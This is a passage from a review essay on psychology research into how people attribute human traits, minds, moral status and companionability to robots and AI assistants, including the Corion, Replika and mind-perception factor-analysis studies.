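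People saw agent and human partners as differing most in agency, which Zhou and colleagues define as the capacity to bring things about intentionally. Agents scored 0.71 lower than people who performed equally well. The result matches the survey in which users doubted most that AI agents act with purpose, and it suggests that people separate doing a task well from meaning to do it. But the gap was much larger face to face (1.25) than through a computer (0.37), where it was not statistically significant, so it may be smaller for chatbots than for robots.

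## What does each dimension change in how people treat an agent?

People may treat an agent that seems warm differently from one that seems rational, even if they find the two equally human overall. The natural prediction is that people will be more reluctant to harm an agent they see as high in Human Nature, because it seems able to feel, and more likely to blame one they see as high in Human Uniqueness, because it seems able to think and restrain itself. Haslam's group tested this with judgements of people. Experiments on AI systems have mostly measured related ideas, such as experience, autonomy and sentience, so they provide only indirect evidence about Haslam's dimensions.

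### Being owed concern and being responsible

Psychologists distinguish a moral patient, which others can treat rightly or wrongly, from a moral agent, which can itself do right or wrong. A baby is only a patient, since hurting one is wrong but nobody blames it for breaking a vase. A healthy adult is both. People might see a program that rejects loan applications as something that can act unfairly but can't be hurt, and a robot puppy as the reverse.

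Gray and Wegner (2009) argue in *Moral typecasting* that a moral act needs both someone who does it and someone it affects. Theft, for example, requires a thief and a victim who loses something. If nobody was harmed, we might say the person had merely acquired the thing.

In the 2007 mind survey, people were more reluctant to harm characters they rated higher in experience and had a stronger desire to punish those they rated higher in agency. This fits the prediction, although the survey did not use Haslam's dimensions.

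In *Blaming, praising, and protecting our humanity* (2011), Bastian, Laham and colleagues applied Haslam's model to moral judgements of people. They considered three kinds of moral status: value as a patient, agency, and responsibility. In two studies, subtle differences in how human someone seemed affected whether others blamed them, praised them, and thought them worthy of moral concern and rehabilitation. Particular human characteristics were linked to particular judgements, so a single humanness score would hide some of the differences in how people treat one another, even when nobody is being openly compared to an animal or a machine.

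### Blame and punishment

The prediction is less accurate when someone has done something terrible. If people excuse those who lack self-control, as they excuse toddlers, they should give an offender who seems animal-like a lighter sentence. Bastian, Denson and Haslam (2013) considered this possibility in *The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice*, but predicted a harsher one.

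Researchers gave people in Australia and the United States descriptions of crimes adapted from news stories. In the first two studies, each participant read about a violent attack, a fraud or the sexual abuse of children. Participants then rated the offender on eight statements, half about Human Nature ("mechanical and cold, like a robot") and half about Human Uniqueness ("lacked self-restraint, like an animal"). In the second and third studies, participants also recommended a punishment, and those who saw the offender as less human recommended harsher ones. This held after the researchers accounted for the type or severity of the crime and for participants' disgust, anger and contempt.

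The study can't show which dimension was responsible, because answers to the eight statements were correlated and the researchers combined them into one score. People who thought an offender was cold, for example, also tended to think he was uncultured. Blame also averaged 6.36 out of 7 in the second study, which left little room for perceived humanness to change it.

The link between dehumanization and punishment is also a correlation. The researchers randomly assigned the crime, but they only measured how human the offender seemed. Someone who already wants a long sentence may describe the offender as less human to justify it. Robert Brennan, Florence Enock and Harriet Over re-examined the link in six preregistered studies, reported in *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions*. They found the link again, but concluded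 that people punish offenders for seeming bad, not for seeming less than human.

Researchers also disagree about how wrongdoing changes the way people see a wrongdoer's mind. According to Gray and Wegner, people tend to cast others as either moral agents, who do good or evil, or moral patients, who have it done to them. In seven studies, those who did good or evil seemed less vulnerable to having it done to them, and those on the receiving end seemed less capable of doing it. This would explain the finding that people are willing to inflict more pain on those who do good. If the theory also applies to machines, an AI system that causes harm should come to seem more capable of planning and less capable of suffering.

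Khamitov, Rotman and Piazza (2016), in *Perceiving the agency of harmful agents*, tested the claim about planning and found the reverse. In their first study, 60 Americans each read one of three descriptions of John, a 23-year-old who either mugs people at night and cheats on his girlfriend, gives food and shelter to those in need, or works in retail. They then rated him on seven capacities from the mind survey, such as making plans and working towards goals. Across six studies, participants saw harmful characters as having less agency and deserving less protection than neutral or kind ones. The researchers chose which version of John each person read about, so his behaviour caused the difference.

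Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies measured agency. Gray and Wegner mostly asked whether a person had acted intentionally and deserved blame or praise, while Khamitov and colleagues asked about reasoning and self-control. A mugger intends to rob people, but observers may still think he has poor judgement. In Khamitov and colleagues' last study, people denied agency to wrongdoers mainly because they inferred a lack of it from the behaviour, and less because they wanted to see the person punished.

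Złotowski's cheating robot fits this distinction. Most students thought it intended to cheat, but they saw, if anything, less Human Uniqueness in it than in the honest robot. Khamitov and colleagues also found the effect with a corporation, which is some evidence that it isn't limited to human wrongdoers.

People may also blame an AI system even if they see little Human Nature or Human Uniqueness in it. *Mindless, Harmless, and Blameworthy*, a reply to a later version of Gray and Wegner's theory, argues that in some situations neither agency nor harm, as researchers usually define them, seems necessary for people to assign blame.

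### Moral protection for an invented assistant

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how an AI's autonomy (the capacity to govern itself) and sentience (the capacity to sense and feel) affect people's protection of it. The study varied the two properties in descriptions of an invented "smart artificial assistant" called Corion.

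In three pilot studies, 374 Americans associated autonomy with free will, independence, self-control and choosing one's own goals. They associated sentience mostly with emotion, pain and pleasure, but also with self-awareness and humanlike intelligence. Sentience is therefore close to Human Nature. Autonomy spans both of Haslam's dimensions, because a will of one's own belongs to Human Nature and self-control to Human Uniqueness.

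The main study consisted of four preregistered experiments with 2,702 Americans in total:

- **Experiment 1** (254 people) varied autonomy. The autonomous Corion turned itself on when a cool breeze lowered the temperature of the room, and decided to read about wind instead of doing calculations. The other Corion stayed off until someone needed it.
- **Experiment 2** (256 people) varied sentience. The sentient Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze and was happy for the rest of the day. The other Corion felt nothing.
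- **Experiment 3** (741 people) varied both, so that Corion had both properties, only one, or neither.
- **Experiment 4** (1,451 people) repeated Experiment 3 without using the words "autonomy" and "sentience" as labels.

All participants then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues stopped for the day. They rated Corion's autonomy, sentience and mind. They also gave their views on whether robots and AIs in general deserve respect and fair treatment, whether they may harm people, and whether governments should ban certain advanced kinds.

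The table shows how much each property changed these ratings, in standard deviations. The figures for Experiments 3 and 4 were converted from the published test statistics. "None" means the difference was not statistically significant.

| Rating | Autonomy, Exp. 1 | Autonomy, Exp. 3 | Autonomy, Exp. 4 | Sentience, Exp. 2 | Sentience, Exp. 3 | Sentience, Exp. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corion has a mind | 1.47 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 2.14 | 2.48 | 1.96 |
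| Corion has the other property | 1.30 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 1.64 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| AIs deserve good treatment | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.24 | None | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Fairness applies to AIs | 0.33 | None | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| AIs may be harmful | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.32 | None | None |
| Support for bans | None | None | None | 0.30 | −0.15 | None |

Sentience had by far the larger effect on whether Corion seemed to have a mind, partly because of the questions used to measure this. The mind score averaged the emotion and cognition questions that Wang and Krumhuber had used for robots, and people who have just read that Corion feels pleasure will naturally agree that it has feelings.

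People also inferred one property from the other. Those who read only that Corion was autonomous rated its sentience about 30 points higher on a scale of 0 to 100 than those who read that it was not autonomous. Those who read only that it was sentient rated its autonomy about 37 points higher. These inferences were much weaker when the description covered both properties, but they did not disappear. An experiment that describes an AI only as emotional is therefore probably changing beliefs about its independence too.

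Both properties strengthened people's view that AIs deserve good treatment, which doesn't support the prediction that only the capacity to feel leads people to protect an agent. In Experiment 4, people who read that Corion had neither property gave AIs less moral consideration than the other three groups did, but those who read that it had both gave no more than those who read that it had one.

Pauketat and colleagues conclude that sentience increased moral consideration more than autonomy did. Experiment 3 shows this clearly, but in the larger Experiment 4 the effects on good treatment were nearly equal (0.28 and 0.24), and in the first two experiments autonomy had the larger effect. Their combined analysis found an average effect of 0.90 for sentience and 0.70 for autonomy, but it includes the ratings of Corion's mind, where the gap is widest. The evidence that sentience matters more for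 protection specifically is therefore modest.

Autonomy also did not make Corion seem less vulnerable, although moral typecasting might suggest it would. It raised both perceived sentience and moral consideration. But this is not a fair test of the theory, because Corion did nothing good or evil in any version, and the story about the unfair boss made it a victim in all of them. A better test would include a version in which Corion cheats a customer.

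Random assignment means the descriptions caused these differences. But the moral effects are small, at most 0.44 standard deviations, compared with up to 2.48 for perceived mind. A reader can accept that a fictional assistant has feelings and barely change their view of how to treat AI. The moral questions also concerned robots and AIs in general, so they didn't measure how people would have treated Corion. Participants could also agree that AIs deserve respect without giving anything up. Wang and Krumhuber's participants did choose between particular robots, and a robot's usefulness affected their choices more than its apparent capacity to suffer.

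These findings aren't evidence about what AI systems deserve. Corion is fictional, and a few sentences were enough to change how much consideration people thought machines should get. People could withhold concern from a system that has feelings or give it to one that has none.

Harmful behaviour may also reduce the protection people give an agent, regardless of what it can feel. *Cruel nature* (2014) argues that earlier research on who is owed moral concern focused on the capacity for pain and pleasure and overlooked perceived harmfulness. In its studies, people granted less moral standing to animals they saw as harmful. If people judge machines the same way, autonomy could lower an AI's moral standing as well as raise it, since in the Corion experiments it made AI seem both more dangerous and more deserving.

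### Threat and unease

Autonomy made people see AI as more harmful in all three experiments that varied it, although the effect was very small in Experiment 4. Sentience did so only in Experiment 2. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that people who read only about sentience assumed that Corion was also autonomous, and that this assumption made them see AI as more harmful. When the description specified both properties, sentience had no clear effect of its own.

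The pattern in the table fits that explanation, but it could also reflect timing. The researchers ran Experiment 3 after ChatGPT's release, when people may have thought about AI differently. If someone repeated Experiment 2 now and sentience by itself still made AI seem more harmful, the researchers' explanation would be more convincing.

In every experiment, participants who saw AI as more harmful were also more likely to support bans on advanced AI, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58. But autonomy never significantly increased support for bans. The correlation may not reflect a causal link, or the effect may have been too small to detect. In Experiment 1, autonomy raised perceived harm by 0.28 standard deviations, and the correlation was 0.51, so if the link were causal, support for bans should have risen by about 0.14 standard deviations. It rose by 0.12, which could easily be chance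 in a sample of 254 people.

Thinking that a machine is dangerous is different from finding it creepy. Someone can be disturbed by a lifelike doll that they know is harmless, or worry about a missile's guidance system without finding it eerie. In *Feeling Robots and Human Zombies* (2012), Gray and Wegner found that machines that seem to feel unsettle people more than machines that seem to act. They argued that this is because people regard feeling as fundamental to humans and missing from machines, a view close to Haslam's account of Human Nature. The "zombies" in the title are people who seem unable to feel, and they are unsettling too.

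In a master's thesis, Sharp (2015) developed a questionnaire on how strongly people believe in a human essence, and found that those with a stronger belief rated an android as creepier. This is a correlation, since researchers can't randomly assign such a belief, but it fits the account that unease comes from a machine intruding on something essentially human.

Other experiments suggest that an AI's capacity to think, and not only its capacity to feel, can make people uneasy. Pauketat and colleagues cite one in which an AI with both cognitive and emotional capacities was scarier than an AI with only one of the two. They also cite work by Stein and colleagues, in which a complex AI felt eerie with or without a humanlike body, while a simple algorithm felt eerie only with one.

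So feeling may mainly make a machine seem creepy, while independence makes it seem dangerous. The Corion experiments can't confirm this because they didn't measure whether people found Corion creepy. It would help to ask the same people whether the same machine seems creepy and whether it seems dangerous.

The robot experiments also seem to conflict with this. In the kitchen task run by Salem and colleagues, the robot with the highest Human Nature score was also the one people liked best and most wanted to live with. This may be because its score was still below the middle of the scale. People may enjoy a lively or friendly machine and become uneasy only when they believe it really feels something.

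### Companionship

People who saw more Human Nature in Aria enjoyed the game with her more, whereas trust in Kadambi and colleagues' chatbot depended mainly on its competence. Companionship could involve both, since people may want a companion that seems to care about them and has something useful to contribute.

*Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* reports an experiment by Jaime Banks and Zhixin Li with 46 people recruited at places such as community fairs, shopping venues and a museum. Only two regularly used an AI companion. Each participant chatted for 15 minutes with "Jackie", a character on the companion app Replika. Beforehand, half read that Jackie thinks, reflects and has a "deep mind and emotion", while the other half read that Jackie computes answers from a database and has no mind or emotion.

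Afterwards, participants rated Jackie's potential as a companion in two respects. Banks and Li call the first "connective coordination", a sense of being in step with the companion and caring for each other. They call the second "eudaimonic exchange", feeling inspired, fulfilled or improved by the relationship. Most participants were sceptical about both.

Describing Jackie as having a mind significantly increased ratings of connection (p = 0.04) but not of personal enrichment (p = 0.57). The reported difference in connection is 0.42 points on a seven-point scale, but the significance tests imply about 0.84, with ratings of roughly 3.0 with the description and 2.1 without it. Even 3.0 is well below the middle of the scale.

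Banks and Li randomly assigned the descriptions, so this part of the study can show cause and effect, but it is not clear that belief in Jackie's mind was the cause. Of the 23 people who had read about a thinking, feeling Jackie, 12 later chose a description of it as a warm, empathetic entity, compared with 6 of the 23 in the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The first text also promised that Jackie "naturally offers meaningful social connections", while the second mentioned only simulated social functions. People who read the first text may have rated connection higher just because of that wording.

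The descriptions also mixed thinking with feeling, so Banks and Li separated the two using what participants had believed about AI before reading them. People who thought that AI can feel saw more potential for connection with Jackie, while those who thought that AI can plan and reason saw more potential for personal enrichment. Banks and Li infer that an AI can become a companion either by seeming to share an experience with the user or by seeming to be a capable source of ideas and support.

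Banks and Li's result is the closest parallel in research on AI companions to the idea that each dimension has its own consequences, but it is correlational. They measured the beliefs first, so a pleasant chat can't have caused them, but general enthusiasm for AI could have caused both the beliefs and the companionship ratings. The two companionship ratings also had a correlation of 0.78, so most of what they measure is shared. After allowing for that overlap, each belief shared only about 11 or 12% of its variation with its own kind of companionship. The analysis included fewer than 40 people, so these separate links might not appear in another sample.

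The conversation did little to change how people saw the machine's mind. Beforehand, participants rated AI in general at 4.24 out of 7 for agency and 2.31 for experience. After fifteen minutes with Jackie, on an app designed to seem emotionally close, they rated Jackie at 3.92 and 2.29. On average, they did not think Jackie felt more than AI in general does.

Banks and Li also looked at whether well-being affects who sees an AI as a companion. Loneliness made almost no difference to how beliefs about AI's mind related to companionship. The belief that AI can think was more closely linked to personal enrichment among people who felt their lives were meaningful, which the researchers interpret as a sign that AI companions may mostly benefit those who are already doing well. This evidence is weak because the difference was the largest found in eight such tests and was not statistically significant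 (p = 0.12), and because the study measured expectations after one chat, not benefits.

They use their results to question rules requiring companion apps to remind users that they are talking to a machine. If a reminder that the AI has no mind makes it seem less companionable, it might weaken support that some users value. But the participants read their description once, before meeting an unfamiliar AI. Someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year might ignore the reminder or be hurt by it, and an experiment with newcomers can't show which.

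## Are there really two dimensions?

The experiments with NAO and Aria gave each agent two scores, which assumes that people judge Human Nature and Human Uniqueness separately. Researchers use "separate" for three different findings:

- **The traits differ in kind.** People may think of "curious" and "polite" as different sorts of human trait. The 2005 adjective ratings by Haslam's group support this, but participants there judged words, not agents.
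- **A person's two ratings do not go together.** If so, knowing how much Human Nature someone sees in a robot says little about how much Human Uniqueness they see in it. Researchers test this with correlations and factor analysis.
- **A change in the agent can move one rating alone.** Only experiments can test this.

The answers can differ, as they do for height and weight. These are different kinds of measurement, but taller people tend to be heavier, and a diet changes weight without changing height.

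The same can happen with ratings of a robot. Suppose five people each rate a plain robot and a cheerful version of it from 1 to 7. **All the numbers in this table are invented.**

| Participant | Human Nature, plain | Human Uniqueness, plain | Human Nature, cheerful | Human Uniqueness, cheerful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Ben | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Chloe | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Dev | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
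| Eva | 5 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| **Average** | **3** | **3** | **4** | **3** |

For each version of the robot, the two ratings correlate at 0.8 across the five people. Dev and Eva readily credit a robot with human traits and Ana doesn't, so a factor analysis would probably find a single factor. But cheerfulness raised everyone's Human Nature rating by a point and didn't change their Human Uniqueness ratings.

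Two ratings could also be unrelated across people even if every improvement to the robot raised both. So the correlation of 0.55 in the NAO quiz isn't evidence against two dimensions, and a correlation of zero would not have shown that a designer can change one without the other.

### Four factors for robots

Real ratings of robots show a similar pattern. In *Perception and evaluation in human-robot interaction*, Spatola, Kühnlenz and Cheng developed a questionnaire by adding traits from Haslam's model to those in existing robot scales. They asked 360 people to each rate a picture of one of 20 robots, ranging from a Roomba to humanoids, on 37 traits. Factor analysis gave four groups of traits, and they kept the four most central traits in each.

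| Factor | Traits kept | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Sociability | Warm, likeable, trustworthy, friendly | 29.9% |
| Disturbance | Scary, creepy, weird, uncanny | 21.1% |
| Agency | Rational, self-reliant, intelligent, intentional | 14.1% |
| Animacy | Human-like, real, alive, natural | 6.7% |

Part of this fits Haslam's model. "Warm", "emotional" and "open-minded" fell under Sociability, while "rational" fell under Agency. But "deep", which Haslam counts as Human Nature, was closer to "rational", though only weakly. The 37 traits did not include "polite", "refined" or "mature", so the factor analysis can't show whether civility belongs with rationality, as Human Uniqueness requires.

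Three follow-up studies found the same four factors. Their results list "conscious" where the published questionnaire has "self-reliant", so they may not have tested exactly the same traits.

In one of these studies, 1,086 people rated five new robots from 1 to 100. A clustering program, which groups people with similar answers, divided them into low and high raters. The low raters averaged 23 for Agency, 17 for Sociability and 15 for Animacy, and the high raters averaged 45, 44 and 32. People who saw more of one human quality in the robots therefore tended to see more of the other two.

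Participants rated Nadine, the most humanlike of the five robots, about as sociable as a much less humanlike robot called Personal Robot, but far higher on Agency. So two robots can differ on one quality and not the other, even when people's ratings of the two qualities are correlated. The study can't show which feature of Nadine led to the higher Agency ratings, because the pictures of the robots differed in many ways.

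In a study by Spatola and colleagues, about half of 81 students talked with a robot that a hidden operator controlled, and the rest only watched it make the same movements. Conversation raised scores for Sociability, Agency and Animacy and lowered those for Disturbance. These changes don't show that the four scores measure one quality, because a robot that chats sensibly shows friendliness and understanding at once.

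### One factor across rocks, cockroaches and people

Tzelios, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception*, concluded that people judge minds on a single scale from no mind to a highly developed one. In four studies, 270 undergraduates rated 40 or 43 entities, including a rock, a cockroach, Apple's assistant Siri, a university and an adult human. They rated each entity on six to nine capacities, such as memory, self-control, morality and hunger. Every student rated every entity on every capacity, unlike respondents to the 2007 mind survey.

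The researchers averaged the ratings over students and looked for the number of dimensions that best described the averages. One dimension explained between 80% and 85% of the variance. They also applied nine rules for choosing the number of dimensions to 500 random resamples of each study's participants. All nine rules favoured one dimension in two studies, and eight of them did in the other two.

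This is strong evidence about how people rank very different things. But averaging removes the differences between raters, so the analysis shows only that entities rated higher on one capacity are usually rated higher on the others. A rock scores low on memory and hunger, and an adult scores high on both. If someone measured the height and weight of every animal from mouse to elephant, nearly all the variation would come from overall size, but height and weight would still be different things.

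A machine that seems to remember but not to get hungry would show up in the remaining 15 to 20%. The four studies also used only 11 capacities between them, none close to friendliness, curiosity or politeness. Tzelios and colleagues acknowledge that a longer list might change the result.

### Three factors within a single mind

In *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) asked people to judge beings on 40 capacities. In the first study, about 400 people each judged either a beetle or a robot. The researchers chose these two because people disagree about what beetles and robots can do, and the disagreements reveal which capacities people attribute together. For example, a participant who thinks a beetle feels pain may also think it feels fear, whatever they believe about its memory.

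Four studies, including one with 21 different beings, all produced three factors:

- **Body** covered hunger, pain, tiredness and fear, and explained 35 to 40% of the variance.
- **Heart** covered embarrassment, pride, love, guilt, self-restraint and telling right from wrong, and explained 26 to 31%.
- **Mind** covered remembering, recognizing someone, seeing and working towards a goal, and explained 16 to 20%.

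Heart combines traits from both of Haslam's dimensions. Love is close to the warmth he counts as Human Nature, but self-restraint and a sense of right and wrong belong to Human Uniqueness. The result for free will fits his model better. To the researchers' surprise, free will fell mainly under Body, alongside hunger and pain. They suspect that people understand it as starting an action without an outside cause. That is close to what Haslam means by individual agency, which he also separates from reasoning and self-control.

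Weisman and colleagues also repeated the 2007 mind survey and again found two dimensions, experience and agency, even with all 40 capacities. They argue that comparing a robot with a baby on one capacity shows how people sort beings, while judging a robot on many capacities shows how people sort the parts of a mind. People may use both schemes, so finding three factors with one method doesn't refute finding two with the other.

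In *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, Malle (2019) also found three factors, but grouped capacities differently. In his first study, 148 students each rated one of 16 agents on 28 capacities. He called the factors Affect (such as hunger, anger and joy), Moral and Mental Regulation (such as shame, having values and deliberating), and Reality Interaction (such as perceiving, remembering and communicating).

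Affect roughly matches Human Nature, and Moral and Mental Regulation roughly matches Human Uniqueness. The two factors correlated at only 0.21. Of these surveys, this one comes closest to Haslam's division. Reality Interaction has no counterpart in his model, probably because dogs and phones can also detect a sound and remember a route, so these capacities don't distinguish people from animals or machines.

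The two sets of three factors differ in where they place social feelings. Weisman and colleagues found that love grouped with self-restraint. In Malle's second study, which covered 54 capacities, love, compassion and gratitude grouped with hunger and pain. An agent that expresses gratitude would therefore score higher on different dimensions depending on which scheme a researcher used.

The number of factors also depends on the statistical rule used to choose it. When Malle asked 100 people which of 60 capacities they would want in a home robot, two common rules suggested six to 13 factors. A stricter method, which compares the results with those from shuffled data, suggested three or four.

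In a later study, 159 people said which feelings and capacities a robot should have. The stricter method still suggested three factors, but Malle preferred five because the three were hard to interpret. With five factors, negative feelings separated from positive and social ones, and moral capacities separated from understanding other minds. People may want a grateful robot without wanting an angry one, although Haslam's emotionality covers both gratitude and anger.

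The number of dimensions can also vary across cultures. Willard and McNamara (2019), in *The Minds of God(s) and Humans*, found two factors, experience and agency, in two North American samples, but three in two Fijian samples, where items about social relationships formed a separate factor.

All these researchers supplied the capacities or traits. In *Mapping Perceptions of Humanness in Speech-Based Intelligent Personal Assistant Interaction*, Doyle, Edwards and colleagues (2019) instead let 21 people describe in their own words how talking to Alexa, Siri and a human researcher differed. The researchers sorted their 266 pairs of contrasting descriptions into eight themes.

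The partner's knowledge accounted for 72 pairs and personal connection for 48. Participants thought the assistants knew facts, while a person could offer opinions and draw on experience. Knowledge from experience doesn't clearly belong to Human Nature or Human Uniqueness, so the usual questionnaires may miss it. But the eight themes are only topics that people mentioned, not necessarily independent dimensions, since one person's ratings on all of them might rise and fall together.

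### A single impression of chatbots that give emotional support

The most recent evidence for combining humanlike qualities comes from people who use chatbots for emotional support. For *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?*, Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,343 such users in the United States and six European countries. Users rated how human the chatbot seemed (anthropomorphism), and how far it seemed to understand their feelings (cognitive empathy) and share them (affective empathy). The researchers had thought these might be separate qualities.

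In a factor analysis of half the sample, the questions about all three qualities loaded on one factor, with loadings between 0.586 and 0.742. The researchers merged these questions into a single scale called "Humanlikeness" and concluded that users form one overall impression of whether a chatbot feels human. They dropped a few questions that fitted poorly, including one about anthropomorphism with a loading of 0.057, so the single factor doesn't cover everything they had counted as seeming human.

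This result bears only partly on Haslam's two dimensions, because users were not asked whether the chatbot was rational, self-controlled, civil or mature. Sharing feelings and understanding them are both close to warmth, so his model is consistent with both falling on one factor. The result fits less well with the 2007 mind survey, which placed recognizing emotions under Agency, whereas these users associated understanding feelings with having them.

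The survey also shows only whether ratings go together. It can't show whether a change in the chatbot could move just one of them, because nobody varied the chatbot and each person answered from their own experience. Some of the overlap probably reflects a general opinion of chatbots. On a measure where 1 means that two scales can't be told apart, Humanlikeness scored 0.73 with privacy, 0.75 with trust and 0.78 with perceived benefits. Whether a company protects someone's messages has little to do with whether its chatbot seems human, so the link with privacy suggests that satisfied users rated everything higher.

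An experiment can still separate qualities that users treat as one. In Kadambi and colleagues' experiment, only cognitive empathy raised trust, perhaps because it made the chatbot seem more competent. A survey of existing impressions could not have shown this difference.

### Two questionnaires with opposite biases

The two questionnaires for robots and virtual agents can assign the same trait to different dimensions. Coldness raises the Human Uniqueness score in the list of traits that Złotowski and colleagues used, but lowers the Human Nature score in the pairs of opposites that Ghafurian and colleagues used. A robot that comes to seem warmer can therefore score lower on Human Uniqueness with the list but not with the pairs.

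Simply liking an agent more also affects scores differently in the two formats. Suppose a participant who likes a robot more rates it one point higher on every desirable trait and one point lower on every undesirable one. Each dimension on the list has five of each, so the changes cancel out and neither score moves. With pairs of opposites, the desirable end is always the human end, so rating the robot one point more favorably on every pair raises both scores by one.

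The list can thus exaggerate the separation between the dimensions, while the pairs can hide it. The gap between NAO's two scores shrank when it showed emotion, but those scores came from the list, which may have produced part of the change. Aria's Human Uniqueness dropped with no clear change in her Human Nature. This result is harder to attribute to the questionnaire, because her ratings came from pairs, which tend to move the two scores together.

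Spatola and colleagues criticize pairs of opposites for the same reason. They point to the Godspeed questionnaires, a widely used set of robot scales built from such pairs, whose scores for anthropomorphism, likeability, animacy and intelligence correlate at 0.69 to 0.89. When they drew on Haslam's model for their own questionnaire, they kept only the desirable traits. This avoids asking the same thing twice, but a robot that people like will then tend to score higher.

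A better solution is to keep both kinds of trait and report them separately, as Crawford and colleagues did with liberals and conservatives.

### Do the scores partly measure liking?

The psychologist Harriet Over has made a broader objection to dehumanization research. Most of the traits researchers use, such as warmth, rationality and refinement, are desirable, so a low score may show only that people dislike someone. If people also think of spite and arrogance as human traits, they may see an enemy as having those traits but lacking the good ones.

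Enock, Tipper and Over (2021), in *Intergroup preference, not dehumanization, explains social biases in emotion attribution*, tested this objection on Leyens's claim that people credit their own group with more uniquely human emotions. Leyens's team had answered the charge of favouritism by finding that people also credit their own group with more of the unpleasant human emotions, such as guilt and melancholy, which liking alone should not produce.

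Enock and colleagues answered that guilt is unpleasant to feel but reflects well on the person who feels it, while schadenfreude is pleasant but unkind to others. So they ran 13 preregistered experiments with 1,690 people. Most of the experiments compared participants' own group with others such as criminals, climate change deniers and people who ignored social distancing rules. With the usual emotions, they broadly reproduced Leyens's effect. When they used kind and unkind emotions instead, participants attributed more kind emotions to their own group and more unkind emotions to the other group. They found no general tendency to deny outsiders uniquely human emotions.

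Enock's team had earlier run seven similar experiments on Haslam's model, comparing participants' own group with political opponents, immigrants or criminals. When the list of traits included undesirable human ones, they again found no sign that people saw the other group as less human.

Liking can't easily explain one finding from Haslam's group. Students claimed undesirable Human Nature traits, such as jealousy, more for themselves than for the average student. Over gives jealousy as an example of a trait that people should be unlikely to claim for their own side. But the students were comparing themselves with other students, not with a group they disliked, so the finding does not show that people dehumanize outsiders.

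The objection also applies to robots, though less strongly. People aren't hostile to NAO, but they like some robots more than others, and the Sociability factor for robots includes the word "likeable". In the kitchen experiment, the robot that gestured wrongly scored highest on both Human Nature and likability.

Other results show that liking is not the whole explanation. Two groups of people who rated the five robots saw equally little sociability, agency and animacy in them, averaging about 19 out of 100, but one group scored the robots at 17 for Disturbance and the other at 48. Seeing a machine as unlike a human is therefore different from finding it unpleasant. Kadambi and colleagues' chatbot also seemed warmer and more trustworthy, but no more human, when it was more competent.

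Liking should also push both scores in the same direction, at least when the rating items are pairs of opposites. It can explain why Human Nature and Human Uniqueness correlate, but it less easily explains an experiment in which only one of them changes. Researchers could test this directly by asking people how much they like each agent, then checking whether equally liked agents still differ in Human Nature.

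### How far the evidence supports two

Word ratings give good support for two ideas of humanness. People treat "curious" and "polite" as human in different senses, and Haslam's group found broadly similar contrasts with animals and robots in three countries.

Studies of how ratings correlate have found anywhere from one to five dimensions, depending on which beings and traits the researchers include, what they ask, and what rule they use to decide how many dimensions to keep. None reproduces Haslam's two lists exactly. This is a reason to doubt that his lists describe how people naturally group an agent's qualities, but not to doubt that people can judge feeling and self-control differently.

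Experiments are the best evidence that one judgement can change without the other, and the most convincing result would be two changes that each affect a different score. Wang and Krumhuber found that a robot's social purpose changed only its emotion ratings and its economic value changed only its cognition ratings, but their questions covered only parts of Haslam's dimensions. Aria's results show the same pattern on Haslam's own dimensions, since silence lowered Human Nature and random emotions lowered Human Uniqueness. In both of these comparisons the other score also fell, by an amount that could be chance, so the separation is not complete.

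Even if one change to an agent affected only Human Nature and another affected only Human Uniqueness, this would show that there are at least two dimensions, not exactly two. Creepiness, social relationships or knowledge gained from experience might each vary independently too, and a questionnaire with only two scores would not detect it.

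## Do humanlike agents change what people count as human?

The experiments on robots and chatbots treat the idea of a human as fixed and measure how close a machine comes to it. Machines might also change that idea, and psychologists have made two seemingly opposite predictions about how.

The first prediction is contrast. People like to see their own group as distinct, so when machines start to reason and write, people emphasize the traits machines still lack. The second is assimilation. When a machine seems to have a mind, people see humans and machines as more alike. Because they still rate machines well below humans, this lowers their view of people, and the average person seems slightly more like a machine.

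Contrast and assimilation could both be real effects because they concern different judgements. Studies of contrast measure which traits people consider essential to being human, while studies of assimilation measure how human other people seem. After reading about an empathetic chatbot, someone could decide that love is more essential to being human than they had thought, and also that the average stranger has less of it.

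### Stressing what machines lack

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin became interested in this question when the program AlphaGo was beating the world's best Go players. As Simmons (2023) reports in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*, they noticed that people discussing such news tended to bring up what AI couldn't yet do. *The AI Effect* (2023) presents the five studies that followed, with 5,111 participants.

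First, 200 people rated how capable humans and AI are on 20 attributes. They rated humans higher on all 20, but the gap was small for ten and large for the other ten.

| Shared with AI (small gap) | Distinctive to humans (large gap) |
|---|---|
| Doing computations | Having culture |
| Using language | Holding beliefs |
| Implementing rules | Having a sense of humor |
| Forecasting the future | Being moral |
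| Using logic | Being spiritual |
| Communicating | Having desires |
| Recognizing faces | Feeling happy |
| Remembering things | Feeling love |
| Sensing temperatures | Having a personality |
| Detecting sounds | Having relationships |

About 800 other people then read an article, either about advances in AI or about the remarkable attributes of trees, and rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who read about AI gave higher ratings to the distinctive attributes. Santoro and Monin had also expected them to rate the shared attributes lower, but did not find this. In a further experiment, simply telling participants that AI was improving had the same effect.

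Among the distinctive attributes, love and desire belong to Human Nature, but being moral and having culture are closer to Human Uniqueness. The experiments therefore show that people give more weight to what they think AI lacks, whichever dimension it falls under.

In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin note that their participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made language models widely known. They wonder whether people who now use such tools routinely still feel threatened. If users now attribute humor or a personality to chatbots, those attributes would move to the "shared" list, and it's unclear whether they would lose the importance they had gained.

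### Playing down what machines have gained

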